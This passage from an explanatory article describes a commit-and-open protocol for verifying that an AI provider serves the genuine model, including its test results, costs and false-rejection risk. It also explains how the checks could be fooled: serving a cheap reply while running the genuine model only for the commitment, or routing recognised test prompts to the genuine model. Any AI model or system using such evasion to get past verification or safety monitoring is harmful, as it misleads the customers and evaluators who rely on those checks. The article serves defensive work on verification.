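2. It computes a hash for each token's record, which is a short code that changes if the record changes. It combines these hashes into a single code and sends that with the reply. This is the commitment.
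3. A verifier then picks random tokens and asks the provider to reveal, or open, their records. The hashes show whether the provider has altered them since it sent the reply.
4. The verifier compares the features with 96 reference patterns from the genuine model.

For each reference pattern, the comparison is

d = average of |f − μ| / σ

where f is a feature's revealed value, μ is the value in the reference pattern and σ is the normal variation between runs. If μ is 2 and σ is 0.1, a revealed value of 2.08 contributes 0.8, while a value of 0.5 contributes 15. The verifier averages d over the patterns it uses and rejects the session if the result is above a fixed threshold.

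The order of the steps matters. In an earlier type of scheme, the verifier asked for an internal measurement only after the customer had received the reply, so a dishonest provider could send customers replies from a cheaper model and run the genuine model only for the verifier. In Liu's comparison, this type of scheme accepted all 11 substitutes, while commit-and-open rejected them all.

The protocol rejected all 17 substitutes, including some that Liu had trained to imitate the genuine model's features. The most successful imitation scored 4.19, above the rejection threshold of 1.509. Computing the commitments added at most 2.1% to the running time with 32 simultaneous requests, but 18.5% with one. Each request needed 224 bytes of extra data.

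Liu tested the protocol only on models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, and leading closed models are probably much larger. The protocol rejected none of 112 honest runs, but with so few runs, the true rate of false rejections could be as high as 2.64%. If the company checked every session, at 400 sessions a day, that would mean up to about ten false accusations daily.

The protocol itself also has a gap, because the commitment doesn't prove that the revealed features came from the text the customer received. A provider could send the cheap model's reply while also running the genuine model to produce the commitment. On the one system Liu measured, this would have saved only about 3% of the running time, so a provider would have little financial reason to do it. But a provider that wanted to hide a weakened or altered reply, as with Fable 5's original safeguard, might not care about the cost.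 Liu suggests closing the gap with secure hardware that can prove which software produced both the reply and the features.

Using the protocol on a closed model would require the provider to publish a sparse autoencoder for it and someone to measure the reference patterns on a genuine copy. If the provider did both, customers would again have to trust it. An external evaluator with access to the model could instead measure the patterns and act as the verifier, which would also avoid sending internal features to every customer.

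Even then, the protocol would verify the model but not the safety score. If the provider's monitor used the same features, the evaluator could perhaps recalculate some of the monitor's scores from the opened records, although 32 features per token might not be enough. Liu did not test this.

The payroll company can run a simpler check itself if the provider scores text that the company submits. It could submit the same old transcripts every week and compare the scores, which should barely change unless the model or probe does. A sudden shift would reveal an unannounced change, and the company would then need to recheck its threshold. Stable scores would be weaker evidence, because a dishonest provider can recognise familiar test prompts and send only those to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues point out.
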